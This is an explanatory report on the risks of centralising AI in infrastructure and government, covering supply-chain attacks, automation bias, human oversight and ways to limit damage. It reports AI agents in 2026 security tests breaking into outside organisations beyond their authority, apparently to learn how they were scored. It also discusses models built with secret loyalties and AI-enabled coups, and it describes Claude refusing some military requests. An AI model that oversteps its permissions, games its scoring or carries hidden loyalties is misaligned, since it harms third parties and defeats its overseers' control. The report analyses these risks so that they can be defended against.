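Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to break into one small water company, and forty companies run separate systems. If the attacker has to start afresh each time, breaking into all forty takes 1,200 days. If the companies instead join one platform that is ten times as hard to break into, the attacker needs 300 days and gets all forty at once. The platform would have to be forty times as hard to break into for the attacker to still need 1,200 days.

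The result reverses if the companies use similar equipment. If the first break-in takes 30 days and each later one takes a day because the same method works, the attacker reaches all forty companies in 69 days, and the platform is the much harder target. The 2026 attacks on American water utilities were closer to this case, since the attackers targeted the same type of controller in many towns.

Counting days leaves out differences between attackers. A well-defended platform may keep out every amateur and most criminals, who could have harmed a few towns each, but a patient hostile state may still get in and would then control every town on the platform.

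An attacker may be able to get in through the AI supply chain, including training data, suppliers and updates, without breaking into the platform directly. Thapa and colleagues warn that a flaw planted there can stay hidden for a long time, and they recommend that operators keep track of every component in their AI systems. With that record, a utility could quickly check whether it uses a component reported as compromised.

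They also warn about "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval or records, for example when an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot. A utility that has avoided a central AI system may still depend on one in this way. If engineers at many utilities consult the same chatbot, an attacker who can influence its answers could mislead all of them, and no inventory would show that the utilities depend on it.

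The evidence for these routes is uneven. CrowdStrike's faulty file showed how far a single update can reach, although no attacker was involved. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility used AI to find a route towards the industrial systems but apparently never reached the controls. The corrupted grid assistant that Thapa and colleagues describe is hypothetical. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker causing a blackout or contaminating water by corrupting an operator's AI model.

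### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI system can also take control that nobody meant to give it, even without an attacker. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what a system has permission to do from what it can do. An engineer may tell an agent to only read pump data, but if the agent's account can also change settings, only the instruction prevents it from doing so.

Agents at two leading AI companies crossed such limits in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging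 Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These incidents showed that agents can leave a test and harm real organisations without anyone ordering them to, and that many copies can do so together. They are weaker evidence about infrastructure, because the agents were taking security tests, in which breaking into computers is part of the task. An agent that schedules pumps might overstep much less often. None of the incidents disrupted electricity or water, and people regained control afterwards.

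Even a low rate of overstepping matters when one model works in many places. If 1,000 agents each do 100 tasks a day and exceed their authority once in 10,000 tasks, staff will face about ten incidents a day. If the incidents are independent, most will be small and staff can deal with them one by one. The OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated but communicated with one another, so their actions were far from independent. A utility that expected its agents to overstep one at a time would be unprepared for several hundred doing so at once.

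### Leaders who no longer need people to obey

A system can also work as its owners intend and still harm the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and intelligence services.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government's reliance on soldiers and police restrains it in two ways. If it badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automated surveillance and weapons weaken both restraints, because a government can then enforce its orders with fewer people. The same technology could help it predict protests, the public's last resort, and stop them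 early.

Replacing people with software can make an abusive order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order must pass through five people, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five comply is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If software that always complies replaces four of them, the chance rises to 80 per cent, because only one person is left who might refuse.

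This change could happen without any leader planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states are doing so and because it saves money. AI systems that stay under control also don't take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. The public might welcome early results such as less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues draw a historical parallel with states that rely mainly on oil income, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

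This argument probably overrates human refusal in some cases. Soldiers and police have carried out many massacres under orders, and people in one unit often share the same fears and prejudices, so their refusals are not independent. Requiring human approval may also achieve little if people barely look at what they approve. Officers who described Israel's Lavender system said this had happened. Designers could build software that refuses certain orders, but whoever controls the software may be able to remove that limit everywhere with one update, which is much easier than changing the minds of 100,000 soldiers.

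*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a faster, deliberate version, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. It focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. Forethought, the research organisation that published it, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

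The argument rests on three risk factors:

- Loyal workers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators now have to rely on other people to stay in power.
- Secret loyalties. Someone who helps to build a model could give it a hidden loyalty that tests are unlikely to find. The army or ministry that later uses the model would believe that it was in control.
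- Exclusive access. A few people could have far more capable AI than everyone else and use it to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

The most direct danger of relying on one supplier is that its model could have a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty in its model, a country with one supplier has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of all its critical systems. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to about 3 per cent, but the chance that all three are disloyal is one in a million. The benefit shrinks if the suppliers share training data, staff or an earlier model, because one person could then compromise several of them.

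A coup could also make it easier for an AI system to take power for itself. A reader on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, argues that plotters who use AI in place of people would have to trust it, since they would have few people left to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters might remove the public's control without gaining control themselves.

No group has yet staged a coup of this kind, and no army or government has the AI workforce such a coup would need. Existing surveillance systems provide better evidence of how governments use AI against the public.

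### Does centralised surveillance lead to more abuse?

In June 2026, Sania and colleagues compared six surveillance and police systems in six countries. They called a system centralised if government leaders could direct it and it combined many sources of data. Sfera, a face-recognition system in the Moscow metro, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in China's Xinjiang region, were the most centralised. Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras in the United States was the least centralised.

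Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way for passengers to pay. Sania and colleagues cite reports that by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Some past protesters also reported that police arrested them before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Russia's law on biometric data exempts security and law-enforcement agencies from its limits.

IJOP combines medical, location, electricity-use and communications data about Xinjiang's residents, and its main targets are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Investigators found that the system used simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, to select people for detention. A government can therefore abuse a system like this without very capable AI, but it needs data from many parts of people's lives, an authority that can act on the data, and nobody able to stop it.

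Abuse can also spread through a system with no centre, such as Flock's camera network. Businesses and residents' associations, which usually have no legal training, own many of the cameras and the data from them. Informal sharing lets federal agencies obtain data that they couldn't otherwise get under state law. Police have to record a reason for each search, but investigators found many of the reasons too vague to check. Flock can't detect when a customer misuses the network, and no single authority can shut all of it down.

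Sania and colleagues conclude that both centralised and fragmented systems can escape oversight. In a centralised system, few institutions can veto what leaders do, while in a fragmented one, responsibility is so spread out that nobody enforces the rules. Their study can't show which kind leads to more abuse, because they chose systems with enough public information in English and looked for features that enable repression before studying features that prevent it. But in their cases, one decision could do more harm in the centralised systems. A single order could turn Sfera against protesters throughout Moscow's metro, while nobody could command all of Flock's customers at once.

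### When the supplier leaves or is removed

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government showed that a user can lose access to an AI model that still works. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance on that scale threatened privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses.

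In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, and they reached different results:

- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, the law in that case defines a supply-chain risk mainly as hostile or malicious conduct.
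- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a second, broader law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The Washington judges ruled 2 to 1 that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. According to PJ Media, the dissenting judge argued that the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" in the law. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

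The ruling also affected contractors, who had no say in the dispute but can't use Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. It doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude, so a company that works for both the military and a civilian agency may need a different model for each.

Military officials had a practical concern as well as a legal one. A commander who relies on a tool needs to know beforehand what it will refuse, especially if the supplier can change that with an update. The court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work but kept its two restrictions.

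Losing a supplier is harder when many users lose it at once. Suppose 40 utilities use the same model, and the country has enough specialists to test replacements for four utilities a month. If the supplier gives three months' notice, 12 utilities will have a tested replacement when it leaves and 28 will not. If the 40 had split evenly among four suppliers, only 10 would have to move, and the specialists could finish in about two and a half months.

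Soldiers and analysts can refuse orders that violate their consciences. As software replaces them, a supplier's restrictions on its use may provide part of that check. But this would give a private company, whose managers voters can't remove, a veto over an elected government. The check also disappears if the government can exclude any supplier that sets limits. Buying from several suppliers reduces the danger of a secret loyalty or a sudden withdrawal, but it also lets a government give its most troubling work to whichever supplier refuses least. Laws and courts are better suited than contracts to setting these limits because they can bind every supplier.

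### Is one system easier to guard?

Supporters of centralisation can reply that one system is easier to inspect and defend than forty. A country may have enough experts for one good audit team but not for forty. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives the most detailed account of how such oversight could work. She considers a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should create such a project.

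In her plan, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model or any expansion of what an existing model is allowed to do. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each one. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and another would be responsible for reducing it.

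Warnings can also travel faster within one organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959 and, in its first year, cut the time for critical information to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With forty separate utilities, someone would have to collect their reports and notice the pattern before anyone could send a warning. She also cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, AI companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models.

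The Flock network also supports the case for centralisation, because abuse in a scattered system can continue for years without anyone seeing its full extent. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, by contrast, belonged to one city government, which could test it and abandon it.

Oversight of a central system is useful only if the overseers are independent of the people who run it. A government that can order an audit of its only system can usually cancel the audit too. Sfera's single owner and clear chain of command made it easier to direct against protesters. Congress would have to create the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, and later governments would have to respect it. Nobody has yet tested such an arrangement on an AI project. Her plan also concerns building AI, so it would need changes before it could protect a power grid or a watch list.

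As with small water utilities, operators can get many of the security benefits without central control by sharing experts and monitoring while keeping the power to change their own settings.

### From disruption to permanent loss

None of these routes leads automatically to permanent loss of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a state in which people survive but can never regain real influence over their future. Severe damage alone doesn't amount to any of these, and neither does a slow recovery, since a country that has not recovered after five years may still recover after ten.

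A disaster becomes permanent only if something fails, the failure spreads, people can't stop it, and they then can't recover from it. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

| Step | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | Faulty updates, a silent alarm program, AI agents that exceeded their authority | How often an AI system in charge of infrastructure would fail |
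| Spread | Blackouts across two countries; millions of computers crashed by one file | A cascade that starts with an AI system and travels through several essential services |
| Failed intervention | Operators missed an hour of warning in 2003; OpenAI took a week to identify its agents | A process that people recognise as dangerous but have no way to stop |
| Failed recovery | Delays of hours, days or months | A loss that nobody could ever reverse |

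The conjectures in the third row are more plausible for a shared system than for separate ones. People first have to notice the problem, find its source and agree on who may act. They may then hesitate because switching off a system that runs hospitals and water pumps would itself do serious harm. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organise them, for example if telephones fail and people stop believing official messages.

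The risk is hard to estimate because the steps are not independent. Suppose a serious failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening in some period, and spread, failed intervention and failed recovery each have a 10 per cent chance once the previous step has occurred. The probability that all four happen is then one in 10,000. If the same AI system also runs the communications and supplies that people need to respond, each of the last three steps might have a 50 per cent chance. The probability of all four would then rise to one in 80, even though the initial failure is no more likely.

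These numbers are invented, and "failed recovery" could mean anything from a lost decade to the end of civilisation. Evidence for a lost decade doesn't establish that the loss would be permanent. Communities and countries differ in what they depend on, and some people would probably keep the skills and resources to rebuild. Anyone arguing convincingly for a permanent loss would have to explain what would prevent rebuilding everywhere, and no past failure of a shared system comes close to showing this.

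People could also lose control gradually, without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore divide the total risk into two parts:

P(permanent loss) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if C happens. The second part includes the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government that prepared only for blackouts and cyber attacks would reduce the first part but might leave the second unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki give no values for these terms because nobody has the data to estimate them.

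Some evidence supports the early steps of the gradual path. Governments and companies are delegating more work to AI, and Sfera and IJOP show that leaders can use automated surveillance to suppress opposition. The later steps are conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that AI will replace people in most of the work that now gives them influence, and that elections, courts and protests will then fail to restore that influence. They acknowledge that democratic institutions might survive in form, which would make the loss hard to recognise while it was happening.

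The events of 2026 count somewhat against the idea that this point is near. The Pentagon could still decide to remove a widely used model and carry on working, and Anthropic could still challenge the government in court and win one of its two cases. The Pentagon depended on having other models to use, and Anthropic depended on judges whom neither side controlled. A country with one AI supplier, whose model advised both the courts and the army, would be less able to rely on either, even if its laws had not changed.

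Researchers can measure some of the steps before the end of either path. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating how often people detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover from a particular disruption. These estimates would help operators choose between designs. But even a long record of recovering from local failures would provide little evidence about a failure that reached every region at once, because in each recorded case an unaffected region could send help.

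## Can human operators catch the system's mistakes?

Most plans for AI in security-critical functions rely on a person to notice and correct the system's mistakes. This sometimes works, as when the operator in Oldsmar saw the wrong lye setting and changed it back. But in 2003, FirstEnergy's control room operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that their alarms had failed. Experiments and accidents give a fair idea of what helps people notice such mistakes.

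### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers consider human operators slow and unreliable, so they automate every task they can. Operators are left with the rarest and hardest cases, which designers couldn't work out how to automate, and lose the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

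An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only watched the plant for years may be a beginner again. When he takes over, he can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from his own clumsy control. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over only when something has gone wrong.

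An operator who takes over from the system also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly when an alarm sounds has had no such preparation.

Citing earlier research, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm has to monitor it for them, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Making staff write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

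Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because staff so rarely have to step in.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. This need for variation is a good reason to keep people in control rooms, but it doesn't mean they will notice a rare mistake in time.

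### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean approving each action beforehand, watching the system with the power to interrupt it, or reviewing its decisions later, and each of these has different requirements.

| Form of oversight | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Enough to check each proposal while it is still useful | The proposal, the reasons for it and a separate way to test them | To refuse or change it while the system waits |
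| Supervision with power to interrupt | Enough to notice, understand and stop a mistake before it does harm | What the AI is doing, and live readings that don't come through it | To stop the AI at once, without asking a manager |
| Review afterwards | Hours to months, but before the mistake recurs too often | Records of inputs, outputs, model versions and results | To reverse decisions and to change or withdraw the system |

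Operators can't check every proposal properly if the AI makes too many. If a proper check takes three minutes, one operator can make 160 checks in an eight-hour shift. If the AI produces 1,000 proposals in that time, the operator has less than 29 seconds for each, not much more than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on some of the names flagged by the Lavender targeting system.

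Supervision works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done

A town whose water tower will run dry in 12 hours easily meets this condition, but a grid can collapse in seconds. Bainbridge concluded that failures that fast require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

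Reviewing past decisions can reveal errors that look reasonable individually, such as a model that keeps sending officers to the same smuggling route, but it can't undo an air strike. It also requires someone to find out what happened after each decision, which border and counter-terrorism agencies often can't do.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence on human approval comes from medicine, where researchers can include wrong advice in invented cases without harming patients. Doctors, like control room staff, are trained professionals who can overrule the software.

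*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half the doctors received error-free suggestions and averaged 84.9 per cent. The other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3 per cent.

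After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had good advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the altered cases may have been about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from the second group missing out on help rather than being misled.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

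Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer on whether the share was above 25 per cent in only 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments.

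*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure from a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Adopting a wrong AI answer caused clear harm in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the harm occurred in 10 per cent of the cases where it was possible. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI too.

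Human oversight fails when people accept the AI's wrong answers, and how often they do so varies a great deal. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. The dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, which may explain the difference.

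Adding a person doesn't automatically improve on the AI's own performance either, and it takes time and money even when it doesn't reduce errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

### Do people lose the skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

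The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients when working without the tool and 25.3 per cent when using it.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods because Poland had suspended a screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully with or without AI, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Doctors also found nearly the same average number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, in both periods.

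A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill among doctors after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more while using the tool, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

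Pedersen and his colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Expecting help may make people less attentive for a while without destroying their skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate long-term study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

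However, these doctors kept examining patients throughout. A grid operator might take manual control only once in several years, and no colonoscopy study measures what happens to a skill after that long without use. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from American and allied security agencies, lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of relying on AI. Bainbridge's argument supports that concern, but the medical evidence neither confirms it nor rules it out.

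### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, and an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the fighter. Patriot ran on conventional automation, not a trained AI model. Breaking Defense reports that the system shot down eight or nine Iraqi missiles, but that two of its 11 launches hit allied aircraft.

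Because ballistic missiles arrive so fast, the Army had set its Patriot batteries to work largely automatically. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel cited by MIT Technology Review, found that the Army had also trained operators to trust the system. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

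Patriot crews' training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their skill at tracking friendly and enemy aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that a general who asked for an investigation was concerned about "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, the Army psychologist who worked on the investigation, later concluded in a report published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the human control described in its manual.

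*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that the Army couldn't combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. So better-trained crews might still have lacked the information to tell that the system was wrong.

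These explanations are compatible. The software made the wrong identification, and the crew had little time, training or outside information to help them catch the mistake. The Army could have changed some of these conditions without new technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways.

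### Does oversight protect the public or the system?

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if the person can't provide it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The promise of oversight still reassures officials and the public, so governments adopt flawed systems that they might otherwise have rejected. When one of these systems does harm, the operator who approved its output takes the blame instead of the officials and companies who chose and built it.

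Green wanted an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He wanted the public to then be able to review that case. He didn't conclude that governments should take people out of these decisions.

The usual reply is that oversight can work if designers and managers provide the right conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI weapons from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that these conditions mostly can't be changed once a system is in use, so it recommends certification before the government awards a contract. This is close to Green's remedy, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about how often an agency could pass such a test. Five conditions come up repeatedly, some with stronger evidence than others.

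Operators need enough time to check the system's output, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will check well. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make people give up right answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth.

Better evidence supports giving operators information that is independent of the AI. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged a situation before seeing the AI's recommendation were harder to mislead. The AI's own explanations are not independent, and *AI Consilium* describes a study in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased advice on clinicians.

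Warnings from other models can help operators catch a system's mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 doctors with AI training, planting errors in three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each case from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The benefit could be smaller in real use, because other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

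Regular practice at the task itself seems to help operators catch the system's mistakes, as the experienced radiologists showed, and a course about AI can't replace it. Even operators with that practice can still miss mistakes.

False alarms take time away from real ones. If an alarm goes off 50 times in an eight-hour shift and each check takes five minutes, the checks take more than four hours, and staff will start to skip them. Some of the Norwegian doctors found their tool's sound signal disturbing, and its false markings could be tiring. A less sensitive alarm goes off less often but misses more, so the designer has to choose between false alarms and misses or find a better detector.

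The fifth condition, no penalty for overruling the machine, has the least experimental support, because volunteers working on invented cases risk little by disagreeing. The reasoning behind it is simple, though. If stopping a correct command costs c and letting a wrong one through costs h, an operator should stop any command whose chance of being wrong is above

c / (c + h)

If letting a wrong command through does ten times as much harm as a needless stop, an operator should stop any command with at least a 9 per cent chance of being wrong. But if managers punish a needless stop as severely as a missed error, the operator's own threshold rises to 50 per cent, and he will let through a command that he thinks has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, a junior sailor can stop a landing, and a needless stop only means that the pilot has to make another approach.

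### Fewer people watching more sites

Centralisation makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Suppose forty water companies each have two people on duty, and a shared platform replaces them with eight people in one control room. If each company has one alert a day that takes ten minutes to handle, the central team spends less than 4 per cent of its time on alerts, so eight people seem more than enough.

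If a faulty update causes an alert at all forty sites at once, the central team needs fifty minutes to handle them. The eighty local staff would have finished in five minutes if each pair shared the work. A manager who sets staffing by the average day's workload won't notice the shortage until the day of the fault.

Separate teams also give more chances to notice a subtle error. If each of forty teams had an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting a flaw in their shared model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. A single central team would need an 87 per cent chance of spotting the flaw to match that. In practice, the forty teams' combined chance would be lower, because they would have similar screens and training and so would tend to miss the same flaws. The team that noticed would also have to warn the others.

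Some of what local staff know never reaches a database. A local operator may know that one tank's level sensor sticks in cold weather, or that a factory uses far more water on Mondays. A central operator sees only a reading within its normal range. Central operators also can't walk over and look in the tank, and if the company has dismissed its local staff, there is nobody on site to check it for them.

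A central team gets more practice at handling serious faults than local operators do. If each site has one every five years, a local operator might see only a few in a career, while a central team covering 40 sites sees about eight a year. The central team can also afford a simulator and specialists in the AI model. Even so, each site needs someone who knows the equipment and has the authority to disconnect it from the platform.

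### Drills and planted errors

Staff can practise handling rare failures before they happen. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Where managers would find that laughable, she suggested giving operators a simulator instead. A simple simulator can teach how the plant behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she recommended teaching general methods of diagnosis, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainees don't.

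An unannounced drill tests both whether staff notice a failure and how they respond to it. For example, a trainer could freeze one reading on a simulator, or switch off the AI at a single site during a quiet period while a second crew stands ready to help. Announcing the drill would remove the hardest part, noticing the failure, because everyone would already be looking for it.

Drills can also make people unsure whether an emergency is real. On 11 September 2001, when civilian controllers reported a hijacking to American air defence staff, one of the first questions was whether it was real or an exercise. Trainers need an agreed signal that ends a drill at once and can't be mistaken for part of it.

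Planted errors give operators practice at catching mistakes in everyday approvals. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was fictional. Practice matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in one image in a hundred.

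Planted errors can also be used to measure how well oversight works. If staff catch 40 out of 50, their catch rate is about 80 per cent, though with so few tests it could be anywhere from 66 to 90. If they caught 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 15 in total, so about 3 got through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and trainers may tend to plant obvious ones.

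Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance was worse with computer help, since operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. To limit the loss of trust, trainers who plant errors can reveal each one immediately and report the AI's real error rate separately. They also need a device between the AI and the equipment that blocks any planted command the operator approves, because the test could otherwise cause an accident.

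Drilling one site at a time can give false confidence when many sites share an AI system. Suppose 40 water plants in a region use the same AI model, each plant needs two people to run it by hand, and only 12 people in the region can do so. A drill at any one plant will succeed, because the 12 can go wherever the drill is. If staff had to switch off the model at every plant at once, 34 plants would have nobody to run them.

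## Which designs limit the damage?

If running 40 water plants by hand takes 80 people and only 12 know how, good training can't make up the shortage. Engineers therefore also try to limit what a faulty AI system can do before anyone notices, and to keep services running without it. In one approach, which Thapa and colleagues call bounded deployment, operators restrict an AI system's authority (what it may do), connectivity (what it can reach) and consequence radius (how far the harm from one failure can extend). Thapa and colleagues want this to be the default for safety-critical or irreversible actions, but they list the architectures and runtime limits it needs as open research problems, partly because many of the tools are still prototypes.

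Most of the individual designs are older than modern AI, and some have a long record in ordinary automation.

| Design | Failure it limits | Failure it leaves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | An AI system, or an intruder using its account, acts outside its task | Harmful actions within the task | Everyday use in computing; pilots of read-only AI tools |
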